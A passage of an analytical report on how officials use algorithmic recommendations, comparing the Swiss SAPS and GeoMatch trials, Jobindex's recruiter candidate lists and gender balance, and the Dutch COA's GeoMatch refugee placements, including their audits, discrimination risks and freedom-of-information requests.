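Swiss officials have not always followed algorithmic advice. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a 2005 trial of a system called SAPS in job offices in five Swiss regions. Caseworkers in these offices decide whether an unemployed person should join a programme such as a language course, computer course or subsidised work. SAPS predicted how many months of stable employment each option would bring over the next year, using a model the researchers built from the records of about 460,000 jobseekers.

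The screen listed each option with the months of stable work it was predicted to lead to. In one example, a jobseeker's predictions were 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after a computer course and 2.7 after training in how to look for a job. The best options were in green and the worst in red. If the top options were not statistically distinguishable, all of them were green, and the researchers advised caseworkers to choose from that group with a slight preference for the highest number.

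SAPS scored each person separately and did not allocate a fixed number of course places, so other people had no effect on a recommendation, unlike in the match for A. Caseworkers met their clients about once a month and had information that the system lacked, such as how motivated a person was or how long the waiting list for a local course had become. They remained completely free to choose.

In each office, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the predictions. They also calculated predictions for the other caseworkers' clients without showing them to anyone. This let them count how often those caseworkers' choices matched the top recommendation by coincidence. The GeoMatch trial allows the same comparison, because its researchers know which canton the tool would have recommended for each control case.

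| How often the choice matched the system's top recommendation | GeoMatch, 2020–2023 | SAPS, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials saw the recommendation | 96.5% | 12% |
| Officials did not see it | 8.5% | 12% |

The difference between the two rows, which is 88 points for GeoMatch and zero for SAPS, is a better measure of influence than the adherence rate alone. Counting every option in the green group as a match raised the SAPS rate to 29 per cent both with and without access. The table leaves out the two SAPS offices in Geneva, where caseworkers almost never opened the predictions.

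Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of the jobseekers in the treatment group, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers with access never opened any. Their interest also declined during the study. But lack of attention cannot fully explain why there was no general shift towards the recommended programmes, because Behncke and colleagues again found no such shift when they estimated the effect of opening a prediction.

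They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that a successful pilot would lead to a system that took decisions away from them. Canadian caseworkers had resisted a similar tool out of the same fear, and the government deleted its database in 2002 before anyone had tried the tool in practice.

Another reason may be that the system's users had different aims from those it was built to serve. In a separate survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40 per cent said their main goal for people with few qualifications was to improve the person's situation, 35 per cent chose a lasting return to work, and only 25 per cent chose a rapid return, which is the first priority under the law. A caseworker who sends an anxious client on a long course to rebuild their confidence may have a good reason to ignore a forecast for the next 12 months, and a clearer explanation of the forecast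 would not change the caseworker's aim.

In a small test of how to present uncertainty, the researchers randomly varied the confidence level that determined which programmes appeared as clearly best. This did not seem to affect caseworkers' behaviour, but it is weak evidence that information about uncertainty is useless. Changing one detail of the predictions was unlikely to make much difference, because caseworkers had not opened most of them, and those they did open had no general effect on their choices.

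Since almost nobody acted on the advice, the experiment cannot show whether the advice was good. Behncke and colleagues propose giving caseworkers incentives in future pilots, such as bonuses for following the system. This would help test the predictions, but it would ruin any test of oversight, because a caseworker who spotted a mistake would lose money by correcting it. Where officials already tend to accept recommendations, it is better to randomise the recommendation itself, as the GeoMatch trial did.

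#### Why two Swiss agencies reacted so differently

The on-screen explanation probably wasn't the main reason users responded differently to the two systems. SAPS gave a forecast for every option, and its users ignored the forecasts. GeoMatch's users followed almost every recommendation, even though they couldn't see whether a canton was optimised or random.

GeoMatch was part of the placement procedure, so officers had to see its suggested canton before a case could move forward, whereas SAPS was a separate website that caseworkers had to remember to open. GeoMatch also replaced a random draw, so officers had little professional pride at stake, while SAPS competed with judgements that caseworkers had formed by talking with clients and probably regarded as the core of their work.

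These comparisons are between two agencies in different decades, so they cannot isolate a cause. Still, they suggest that a designer should find out how officials made the decision before the software arrived. A placement officer who is used to accepting whichever canton is drawn may need a reason to stop and check, while a caseworker with years of experience may first need a reason to open the page.

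### Recommendations for recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex is a job portal and recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and usually contact 15 to 25 of them. In 2023, the company added a list of 100 recommended candidates, which appears before the recruiter starts searching. The model scores each CV against the vacancy using the text of both. It was trained on the positive and negative replies of people whom recruiters had contacted before.

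NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises an analysis by Kaya and Bogers of 41,390 vacancies over 17 months. The first months resembled the experience with SAPS, as old habits and a lack of trust in AI held back adoption. Pairing recruiters with recommendations later showed promise across many kinds of jobs and recruiters.

Kaya and Bogers used 27 months of records to study gender bias. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of the 58,765 vacancies, or 63 per cent. They did not have to contact anyone on the lists they checked.

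#### Measuring gender balance

The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. If a database contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men and a recruiter contacts eight women and ten men, the ratio is 0.8 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 0.80. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate, and lower values mean that women are under-represented.

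| Candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| System's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, people from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the top candidates on each list, contacting the same number as the recruiter did.

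The best evidence that recruiters improved the balance comes from the vacancies where they checked the list. The system's top recommendations for those vacancies had a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters chose from the same lists had a ratio of 0.79. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement. The recruiters made it without seeing candidates' names or gender.

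Kaya and Bogers think closer attention may be the reason. When recruiters searched alone, the ratio was 0.69 among people whose short profiles they saw and 0.81 among those they contacted. The increase is consistent with careful reading producing fairer choices, but the researchers did not vary how much time recruiters had. The women in the search results may also have been better qualified on average than the men.

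#### Checked and skipped vacancies

The evidence that checking the list leads to fairer results is weaker, because recruiters chose when to check it and the ratio depends on the mix of vacancies. If recruiters checked the list more often for secretarial jobs than for construction jobs, the ratio would be higher for vacancies where they checked it even if the list had no effect.

The system's own recommendations can be used to estimate how much the recruiters' choice of vacancies to check affected the results, because the same model produced a list for every vacancy. The fairness ratio of these lists was 0.710 for the checked vacancies and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 for the skipped ones. The model's lists were therefore about 0.03 fairer for the checked vacancies than for the skipped ones. The recruiters' results averaged 0.813 and 0.854, a gap of about 0.04, so most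 of the gap could come from the kinds of vacancies involved, although this is a rough calculation from averages. The paper's text gives the gap as 0.063, which does not match those averages.

Jobindex could settle the question with an experiment that shows the list for a random selection of vacancies. The list already appears at a fixed point in the recruiter's work, so the company could leave it out for the other vacancies without changing anything else.

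#### Balance within occupations

Part of the imbalance exists because some occupations have few women. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared the people contacted for each job category with the CVs in that category. Women were still under-represented in about 85 per cent of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, although most CVs in the latter category belonged to women. For medical secretaries it was 2.43, so women were more than twice as likely as men to hear from a recruiter.

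An average of 0.85 can therefore hide large imbalances in both directions. A recruiter who looks at one vacancy sees about 20 contacts, which is too few to notice a consistent preference. Jobindex would need to monitor results by occupation and tell recruiters where it found a pattern.

#### From contacts to hires

Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired. About 15 per cent of the people contacted replied positively, 14 per cent replied negatively, and the rest did not reply. Vacancies with a better gender balance had very slightly more positive replies, so there is no sign that fairness reduced candidates' interest. But an interested candidate may still be unsuitable, and employers can still choose unfairly at the interview even if the list of contacts was fair.

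Zhao and Wei (2026) warn in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, that behavioural records mix together who appeared on the screen, whom people preferred and who was qualified. The Jobindex data have the same problem. They are good evidence of whom recruiters contacted, but they cannot show that the system or the recruiters found the best people.

#### Adding people instead of approving a list

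Judging by the ratios in the table, recruiters seem to have taken only about a quarter of their contacts from the recommended list when they checked it, and to have found the rest themselves. Finding candidates themselves lets recruiters correct an error that a simple approval screen would hide. If they could only remove names from a list of 100, they could not add a qualified woman whom the model ranked 150th.

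Placement officers have less room to work this way, because giving one person a slot takes it from another. A recruiter can contact an extra candidate without taking anything from the others, at least until the employer has to choose.

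## Documents and audits of a deployed system in the Netherlands

The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) accommodates asylum seekers in the Netherlands and decides which region and municipality will house those who receive a residence permit. In 2021 it began a project with GeoMatch's developers, the Immigration Policy Lab, to improve these placements. Most of the public evidence about the Dutch version comes from documents, which contain more information than the Swiss trial did about what an agency lets its staff see, but much less about what the staff do.

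Refugees in the Netherlands cannot choose where they live. Since 2016, the government has aimed to place them where their prospects for work or education are best, according to *Een passende plek voor statushouders* (2024), a summary from WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. Staff at first did this by hand. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they used "hard" and "soft" criteria to recommend one or more labour market regions for each person. The government's economic policy bureau first suggested using an algorithm. Vermeulen (2018), in *Regionale plaatsing vergunninghouders en kans op werk*, reported that changing the regional quotas would hardly raise refugees' chances of work, and presented GeoMatch's method as a way to choose who goes where within those quotas.

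### Two accounts of the procedure

The Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an official entry last changed on 26 August 2024, describes the procedure as follows:

1. GeoMatch compares a person's details with the records of earlier refugees and advises three of the 35 labour market regions.
2. A COA employee reviews the advice and considers other factors, such as the person's social network and wishes.
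3. The employee chooses a region. If it differs from the advice, COA records the reason.
4. Every month, COA checks the quality and speed of the recommendations, how many of them employees follow, and whether there are unintended effects such as discrimination.

The documents describe a fairly complete system of oversight. It may exceed what the law requires, since refugee placement probably isn't a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.

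Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) give a less reassuring account in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*. With journalists from the investigative outlet Follow the Money, they obtained 35 documents through freedom of information requests. They focused on COA's project plan, the developers' technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte.

In their account, an employee interviews the refugee and then receives three regions from GeoMatch. The employee can add up to three more, and a separate decision-maker picks one from the combined list. This is compatible with the register if the decision-maker also works for COA, but it changes the oversight, because the person who picks the region may never have met the family. The interviewer, who knows the family, cannot make the final choice or remove a region that GeoMatch suggested.

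The procedure in the register also doesn't require anybody to record reasons for a choice that follows the algorithm's advice, even when the decision-maker passes over a region the interviewer added. For example, if an interviewer adds Twente because a refugee's brother lives there, the decision-maker can choose one of GeoMatch's regions instead without recording why.

The employee asks about family, health and work before seeing the recommendation, so the recommendation cannot influence the questions. The disadvantage is that the refugee leaves the interview before there is a recommendation to explain, which Alajak and colleagues consider one reason refugees never receive a justification. A short second conversation would solve this but take more staff time.

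### What employees can see and contest

An appendix to the technical documentation has 35 charts, one for each region, that rank the model's inputs by their influence on its predictions. COA agreed with the developers not to show these charts to employees. The developers said that "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture" of COA's aims. Alajak and colleagues object that employees therefore cannot see whether GeoMatch left out somebody's work history, challenge its reasoning, or explain it to the refugee.

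The developers have a point, because an employee who saw only A's own scores would think X was the better recommendation. But this is a reason to give employees more information about the other people who need places. The charts describe how a model works across all past refugees, so they would not have provided that information and cannot explain one person's recommendation.

A more useful display would split the score that GeoMatch uses to rank regions into its parts. According to Alajak and colleagues, the score combines a family's chance of work in a region, the effect of the placement on later arrivals, and whether the region has received too many or too few people so far. For A, a screen might show a 0.60 chance of work at X, minus 0.35 for the loss to others, and a 0.50 chance at Y with no deduction. An employee could understand that in a few seconds and then ask whether A's own chance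 at X was really only 0.60.

Employees cannot examine the reasoning behind the result, but they can still contest it by adding regions. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* therefore overstates the change when it quotes two of the researchers as saying that human oversight "is eliminated altogether". The researchers' own article describes a weakened human role, which the evidence supports.

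Refugees have less power than employees. COA's website tells them that a computer system estimates their chances of work in different regions, but gives few details and no information about opting out. The work instructions don't tell employees how to explain the system. COA's project plan promises transparency, but mainly as a way to gain the trust of municipalities. It also presents GeoMatch as more objective than employees' intuition. This is hard to reconcile with the register, in which the same employees' judgement is the main safeguard.

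### The audit and the risk of discrimination

COA commissioned Deloitte to audit GeoMatch's technical and ethical aspects. Alajak and colleagues report two main concerns from the 49-page audit. GeoMatch appeared to use more inputs than it needed, which they think threatens the reliability and impartiality of its predictions. Deloitte also did not examine key safeguards, so it remained uncertain whether the system fully complied with the GDPR and whether personal data could leak outside the EU.

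Another consultancy, Berenschot, assessed the risks to privacy and other rights. It noted that GeoMatch doesn't use ethnicity or religion directly, but that country of birth and language can stand in for them. Utrecht University quotes a warning of "a high risk of discrimination" from one of the reports COA received.

Alajak and colleagues then examined the 35 charts. Age and the date of placement consistently had the most influence, and country of origin, language, sex and marital status also ranked high. Experience in particular industries ranked low, even where one would expect it to matter, such as IT experience in the technology region around Eindhoven. They conclude that GeoMatch does not match people by skills in any meaningful way, and that its reliance on personal characteristics creates a disproportionate risk of discrimination.

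The charts are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show that these characteristics decide where people go. Each chart shows how well an input predicts employment within one region, whereas a placement depends on differences between regions. Suppose A is older than most refugees, and age lowers both of A's scores by 0.20, to 0.40 at X and 0.30 at Y. Age is then very influential in both models, but the optimiser still sends A to Y, because that gives a total of 0.85 and the alternative gives 0.60. Age would change the placement only if it lowered A's chances more in one region than in the other.

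The low ranking of work experience is also hard to interpret because the model splits it into about a dozen inputs, one for each industry. Each input may apply to few refugees, so it can look unimportant even if work experience matters a good deal overall.

The developers' documentation projects annual savings of €5.3 million from lower benefits and higher tax revenue, and €4.5 million without sensitive inputs such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues argue that the difference shows ethnic profiling is central to the business case, although about 85 per cent of the projected savings did not depend on these inputs. According to the Algorithm Register, COA uses ethnicity and religion only to check for bias, though the model does use country of origin and native language. COA has not disclosed the final list of inputs despite several requests.

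Some of their other criticisms concern things that no employee could notice on a screen:

- **People who moved.** The developers left out refugees who had moved on to another region, because it was unclear which region should get the credit for their later employment. About 20 per cent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. If people who can't find work are the most likely to leave, a region will look better than it was.
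- **A generous definition of success.** One day of work during the first year in a new home counts as finding employment. The register also mentions income as a second target.
- **No data on vacancies.** GeoMatch learns only from what happened to earlier refugees. If employers in a region turned away Somali applicants, it would predict poor results for the next Somali arrivals, and the prediction might be accurate.
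- **Family scores.** GeoMatch uses the chance that at least one family member finds work. Suppose a husband's chance is 0.52 in one region and 0.40 in another, and his wife's is 0.10 and 0.25. The first region scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.55, although the couple could expect more jobs between them in the second (0.65 against 0.62).

The lack of data on vacancies would be hard to fix. Work minister Aartsen (2026) and the asylum minister told parliament in a written answer that nobody keeps statistics on how well refugees' foreign experience or diplomas fit the sectors with shortages.

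### Research on fairness between groups

Alajak and colleagues had no figures on how different groups fared under GeoMatch. The closest comparison is a simulation of Germany in *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration*, by Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues. They knew of only two earlier studies of fairness between groups in refugee matching, one by Freund and colleagues and one by Bansak and Marten.

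Researchers trained prediction models on a survey of 6,312 refugees, then simulated arrivals from 2016 to 2021 to compare Germany's near-random distribution among the 16 federal states with two optimised versions. One version maximised predicted employment, and the other maximised predicted social contact with people from outside the refugee's own region of the world. Both kept to the states' quotas.

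| Compared with the existing distribution | Optimised for employment | Optimised for social contact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +4.6% | No significant change |
| Social contact | +1.2% | +4.8% |
| Inequity rose between | Men and women, age groups, states | States |
| No significant change in inequity between | Regions of origin, religions, levels of schooling | Regions of origin, religions, levels of schooling |

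The employment version sent people with good prospects to states where refugees did well, and people with poor prospects to states with problems such as high unemployment. This follows from maximising the total number of expected jobs. Suppose one person's chance of work is 0.60 in a strong region and 0.40 in a weak one, and another person's chances are 0.15 and 0.10. Sending the first person to the strong region and the second to the weak one produces 0.70 expected jobs, while the reverse produces 0.55. Alajak and colleagues predicted this pattern for the Netherlands, and the simulation supports their prediction.

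It gives less support to their concern about ethnicity, since inequity between regions of origin did not rise. But these were broad regions such as Western Asia, which would hide a difference between, say, Syrians and Iraqis.

Kappenberger and colleagues measured inequity as how far the groups' average outcomes were from being equal. If employment rose from 40 to 44 per cent among men and from 20 to 21 per cent among women, both groups would be better off but inequity would increase. The result for sex therefore does not mean that women did worse than under the existing system.

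The simulation used a single model for all states, whereas GeoMatch has one for each region, so it did not test GeoMatch itself. The employment model was also weak, and only 43 per cent of the people it classified as working actually were. The researchers used the same predictions to place people and to judge the results, so the gains could be exaggerated.

### Why a disparity is invisible in a single case

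Suppose a matching system sends 30 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women to regions with poor job prospects. An employee who places 20 women would expect eight to go there, compared with six if the system treated women like men. Chance alone often produces a difference of two, so even an employee who kept count would have no reason to suspect a problem. Among 2,000 women, the numbers would be 800 and 600, and chance would rarely change the 600 by more than 40.

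Each individual recommendation could also be defensible and its explanation accurate, and a clearer explanation would only make the employee more comfortable with it.

Computable, a trade publication, reports that Dutch officials checked about 21,500 students for grant fraud between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of a risk score. The score was higher for students who were younger, in vocational education, or living close to their parents. An official might well find that last detail suspicious in a student who claimed to have left home. The checks fell disproportionately on students with Turkish, Moroccan or Antillean backgrounds, although none of these inputs was ethnicity. The government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants.

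Finding such a pattern requires data that the official handling a case doesn't have and usually should not have. A later analysis of the grant checks used data on migration background from the national statistics office. It examined the risk score and the officials' selection of students separately, since either could have caused the disparity. An audit of GeoMatch could likewise examine the system's three regions, the regions that interviewers add and the decision-makers' final choices separately.

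Auditors can also rerun the system under different conditions. They could change "female" to "male" in 10,000 files and count how many recommendations change, or retrain the model without country of origin and see who would go elsewhere. An interface could offer the first test for a single case. An employee could then see whether sex had directly affected that recommendation, but not whether women as a group were worse off.

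An audit cannot settle whether a disparity is unfair. If women are matched to weaker regions because more of them arrive with small children and need particular childcare, COA has to decide whether that reason is acceptable.

COA's monthly checks are the right place to look for disparities, provided that COA compares groups and publishes the results. The checks cannot show within a month whether placements led to work, because the main outcome covers the first year in a new home. COA planned to raise employment in that year by four percentage points, or about a third, which implies a starting level of around 12 per cent. That target is ambitious, given that the Swiss trial found almost no difference in the first year.

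### Replies from COA, the developers and the government

Neither COA nor the developers appear to have published a detailed reply to the study, so their position has to be pieced together from other sources. Staff from both did answer the researchers' questions at a conference in May 2025. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*, a project page from a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes GeoMatch as a way to help placement officers identify the best locations. It also outlines a plan to test the tool in a randomised trial and introduce it permanently if the trial succeeds. On discrimination, COA says in the register that it regularly checks the algorithm for bias.

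The researchers want COA to stop at least until people can understand and properly audit the system. According to Utrecht University, COA intends to go ahead on a large scale. The trial could show whether GeoMatch raises employment, but a higher average would not answer the objection about discrimination.

The study also seems to have received no official response in 2026, but political pressure to get refugees into work has continued. In September 2026 Aartsen confirmed the government's aim of having 75,000 more refugees and asylum seekers in work by December 2030. That pressure makes a tool meant to raise employment attractive, and it may make officials less willing to wait for an audit.

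### What the documents leave out

Documents are strong evidence of rules and intentions, such as an agreement to withhold charts from employees, but poor evidence of what happens at work. The written procedure would be the same whether decision-makers chose the interviewer's region in nearly every disputed case or almost never. Alajak and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke to neither refugees nor caseworkers.

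The journalists did ask for information about practice. In *Woo-verzoek*, Davidson (2023) requested bias tests and results from the pilot. Almost nine months later, COA's *besluit inzake uw verzoek op grond van de Wet open overheid* (2024) granted the request in part. The accompanying *Inventarislijst* lists five documents, including an earlier version of Deloitte's audit with some passages removed for privacy. COA also notes in the decision that the law does not oblige an agency to create documents that don't exist. A request therefore could not have produced a figure for how often decision-makers chose an interviewer's region if nobody at COA had calculated it.

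Schot (2025) asked for the trial's design, stopping criteria, and acceptance rates in *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch*. COA released a monitoring report from April 2025 and withheld three from earlier that year. Alajak and colleagues do not report an adherence rate.

They report no employment results from the pilot either. The journalists' own article is headlined *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt* ("Big data promises refugees better job prospects, but the opposite turns out to be true"; Schot and Davidson, 2025). Establishing that would require comparing employment with and without GeoMatch.

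#### What recorded reasons could reveal

Published in summary form, the reasons that COA records for departing from GeoMatch's advice would be useful evidence about oversight.

| Pattern in the records | What it might mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Most reasons concern relatives in another region | Employees are adding facts that GeoMatch lacks | Whether it could take family ties into account before giving advice |
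| Many reasons concern jobs, such as a lack of work for welders | Employees doubt the scores | Whether the people concerned found work in the region the employee chose |
| Overrides are much more common for one nationality | The scores are poor for this group, or employees are biased | Reasons and later employment by nationality |
| One office overrides 2 per cent of the advice and another 15 per cent | Training, workload or management differs | Whether the two offices receive similar cases |
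| Nearly every reason is the same stock phrase | Employees are filling in a form to get past it | A sample of complete files |

The adherence rate would need a clear definition, because GeoMatch suggests three regions. A decision-maker who takes its third suggestion is still following the advice, so the rate will tend to be higher than for a tool that suggests only one. As in the SAPS trial, COA would also need to compare the rate with how often employees who had not seen the advice chose one of the suggested regions.

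Even a true and sensible reason, such as "has a sister in Groningen", could not show whether the override was right. People may also write down the reason that is easiest to defend instead of the one that persuaded them. The records cover only overrides, so they omit bad recommendations that everybody accepted.

Privacy limits how much detail COA could publish. If it placed 10,000 people a year and overrode the advice for 5 per cent of them, there would be 500 overrides, or about 14 per region. With numbers this small, a table by region, nationality and reason would make individuals identifiable. Publishing only national totals by type of reason would avoid most of this risk, and outside auditors could examine the finer detail in confidence.
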